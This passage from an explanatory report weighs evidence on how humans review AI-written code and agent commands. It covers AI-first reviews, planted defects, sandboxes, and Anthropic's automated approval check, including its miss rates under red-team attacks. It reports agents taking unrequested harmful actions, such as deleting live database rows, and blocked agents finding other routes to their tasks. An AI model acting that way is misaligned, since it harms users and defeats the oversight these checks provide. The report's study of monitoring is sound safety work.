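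The forcing designs made almost no difference over all the meals, because they seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful of good advice as well as bad. When the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs, according to a rough calculation from the averages. The extra doubt could still be worthwhile in code review, where missing a security hole can do far more harm than questioning sound code.

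The experiment found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so it doesn't show that choosing first works better than waiting or clicking. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also rated these designs slightly lower on liking and trust, but those differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a team that picks the tool its reviewers like best may pick one that makes them less careful.

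*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* later reported that giving people only part of the AI's explanation also reduced their reliance on wrong advice, in experiments on finding the shortest route through a network and on correcting spelling and grammar. But *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) warns that measures to stop people relying on AI too much can make them rely on it too little, and that the effects vary by task.

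It isn't obvious how to apply this to code that an agent has already written. A developer who wrote their own version first would lose most of the time the agent saved. They could instead list the requirements before opening the agent's code. For a password reset, these would include single-use links that expire. The list might make a missing expiry check easier to notice, but none of these experiments tested this.

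### An AI review before the human one

Many teams now have an AI model comment on a change before a person reviews it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the person's review. The researchers planted 48 problems in small programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers did a third of the reviews alone and another third starting from a review by ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that mentioned every planted problem. The researchers had prepared this review themselves but presented it as AI-written.

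| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed in the review provided, on average | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's review made the final reviews longer but didn't help developers find more of the planted problems. Developers kept most of its comments, 7.1 of 8.8 on average. (Tufano and colleagues report that 89% were kept, but these averages give 81%.) Two outside developers rated the extra problems ChatGPT raised as less serious than the planted ones. In one program, ChatGPT missed that the code wrote hexadecimal numbers in base 8 instead of base 16.

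The developers concentrated mostly on the lines that the AI review had mentioned, so they found few planted problems beyond the 42% that ChatGPT had found on average. If ChatGPT and a developer had worked separately, and the problems they missed had been unrelated, together they would have found about 71%. The true figure would probably be lower, because some problems are hard for both. The possible improvement still illustrates why Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted theirs, though the study didn't test that order.

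Starting from an AI review didn't save developers time either, even when the review listed every planted problem, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Reviewing the code separately from the AI might therefore take little extra time.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a newer model would probably find more of the problems. That could help, since developers reported nearly all the problems when the review they were given listed every one. But a better AI reviewer could still draw attention away from the problems it missed. The programs were also short, at 75 to 528 lines, and hadn't been written by a coding agent.

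Field studies have looked mainly at what developers think of AI reviews. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that showed an AI review at the start and one that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the review at the start, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Starting with an AI review seems to have narrowed reviewers' attention in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. For *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight expert developers at Ericsson judged AI reviews of ten pieces of code. They complained, among other things, that comments were irrelevant or completely wrong. Developers' preferences and opinions don't show whether reviewers catch more defects with AI reviews.

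### Planting errors to test reviewers

A team could also plant errors in its reviewers' ordinary work. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to scans of real luggage. This could both measure the catch rate and keep reviewers alert.

A team can use planted defects to estimate how many real ones escape. If reviewers catch half of the planted defects and also find 30 real ones, there were probably about 60 real defects, of which 30 escaped. This holds only if the planted defects are as hard to notice as the real ones. A useful estimate also requires many planted defects. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. With 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%. A team could therefore measure its overall catch rate more easily than any one reviewer's.

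It is less clear that planted errors would keep code reviewers alert, because the visual search experiments give mixed evidence. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, raising the share of displays with a target tool from 2% to 10% helped only people who couldn't correct their answers. Code reviewers can usually change their minds before a merge, so planted errors may not help them.

Planting errors also takes up reviewers' time. To raise the share of defective changes from 2% to 10%, a team would have to add about nine fake defective changes to every 100 real ones and make sure that nobody merged them. Fake commands at a permission prompt are safer because, as in Anthropic's experiment, only the text on the screen has to change.

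Anthropic and Tufano et al. planted errors only to measure how people performed. None of the experiments on code or commands described here tested whether planting errors regularly makes reviewers more careful.

### Fewer prompts and automated approval

If people approve commands carelessly because they see too many prompts, showing them fewer might help. Sandboxes reduce the number of prompts, and Cursor's sandboxed agents stop less often than others. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need network access break the isolation.

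Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more attentive to the ones that remain. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts didn't stop a larger share of the unrequested actions. The stronger argument for a sandbox is that it limits the damage from a bad command even if nobody reads the prompt.

In tests Anthropic published in March 2026, the automated approval check in auto mode missed 17% of 52 real unauthorised actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The examples were also limited to actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the check might miss a larger share of harmful actions that nobody noticed.

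Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to test the check with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks included some that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

The false alarms seem to cause little disruption, because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task. But they make it hard to tell how much harm the check prevents. Anthropic reports that the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, and calls this evidence that it is "doing real work". At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block, so false alarms alone could explain the figure. Some of the blocks at Gusto may still have stopped harmful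 actions.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at its business customers open about 25% more pull requests. Part of this difference may be because busier developers choose auto mode. If the mode does raise output, reviewers have more to read at the last check.

Whether automated approval improves safety depends on how carefully the user was reviewing actions before. Paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the automated check did, so the check is probably an improvement for someone who approves everything by reflex. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backward for people who review every action carefully. It recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers use.

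### Harm in real sessions with and without the check

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It looked only at sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

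This evidence for the check is stronger for coming from real work, but users chose their own mode. Those with the riskiest work may have chosen manual approval, as Anthropic advises and the cloud engineer at Gusto does. Serious harm could then be more common in manual sessions even if people reviewed commands as well as the check did.

The rates of serious harm among flagged sessions also don't show the risk per session, because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of 10,000 manual sessions, and 6.3% of those contain serious harm. Suppose they also flag 260 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those sessions are longer, and 2.4% of those contain serious harm. Each mode would then have about six harmful sessions per 10,000, so the risk per session would be the same. If the systems instead flag a larger share of manual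 sessions, the check's advantage would be bigger than it looks.

The ratings could also be biased. When a user approves a command the agent proposed, the AI model has to classify whether the user explicitly asked for it. Classification mistakes could affect manual sessions more, because they contain more approvals. Sessions from people who share their data may also differ from other sessions.

A better test would randomly assign users to manual approval or auto mode and count serious harms across all their sessions. Until someone does this, the comparison is only weak evidence that auto mode reduces harm in real work.

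### Sorting changes by risk

Reviewers with limited time could focus on the changes most likely to cause harm. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that an AI model review every change and that a person then decide which also need human review. The paper tested how well AI models judge code, but it only proposes this process.

The reading-time model from earlier can show how well a team must sort changes by risk to catch more defects than it would by spending equal time on each. Suppose a team has 100 hours to review 1,000 changes. If it spends six minutes on each, reviewers catch 18% of the defects. If it spends an hour on each of the 100 changes it ranks riskiest and skips the rest, reviewers catch 86% of the defects in those 100. If those changes contain half of all defects, reviewers catch 43% of the total. Sorting does better than equal time as long as the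 100 changes contain at least 21% of all defects, about twice the 10% expected if the team picked them at random.

This threshold is easy to meet, but the calculation treats every defect as equally serious and assumes that nobody looks at the other 900 changes. A change to an email template might seem harmless but send reset links to an attacker's server. When reviewers skip changes, fewer people also learn how the code works. Most respondents to the LeadDev survey said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, so choosing which changes to review may be the hardest part.

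*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes a project with JetBrains in which developers helped design tools for reviewing large AI-written changes. It reports that such review is difficult partly because the AI presents risky and harmless code with equal confidence. This kind of project can show what reviewers want, but finding out whether the tools help them catch more defects would require a trial.

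### Rotating reviewers and auditing approvals

Yu and colleagues, who found that reviewers approved more of agents' changes over time, recommend three measures, none of which they tested:

- **Rotation.** Teams would stop any one person from reviewing too large a share of the agents' changes. This might help if people become careless through repetition. But a new reviewer may know less about the code and so miss more defects. Rotation also doesn't reduce the total amount of work.
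- **Audits of approval streaks.** A second person would check the work of anyone who approves many changes in a row. With a good agent, though, long streaks are normal. If 98% of changes deserve approval, even a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of approving the next 50. A streak can be a reason to check a sample of someone's approvals, but it isn't evidence of carelessness.
- **Dashboards.** Reviewers would see how their approval rate changes over time, alongside defects that surface later. Of the three, this comes closest to showing whether a rising approval rate is justified. But it requires a team to trace defects back to the changes that caused them, and few of LeadDev's respondents said their organisation even tracks defects that reach production.

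Agarwal and colleagues argue that a team's expertise and how it organises review determine whether coding agents improve or harm its software. Researchers could test that claim by randomly assigning some teams to adopt one of these measures and planting the same defects in every team's work.
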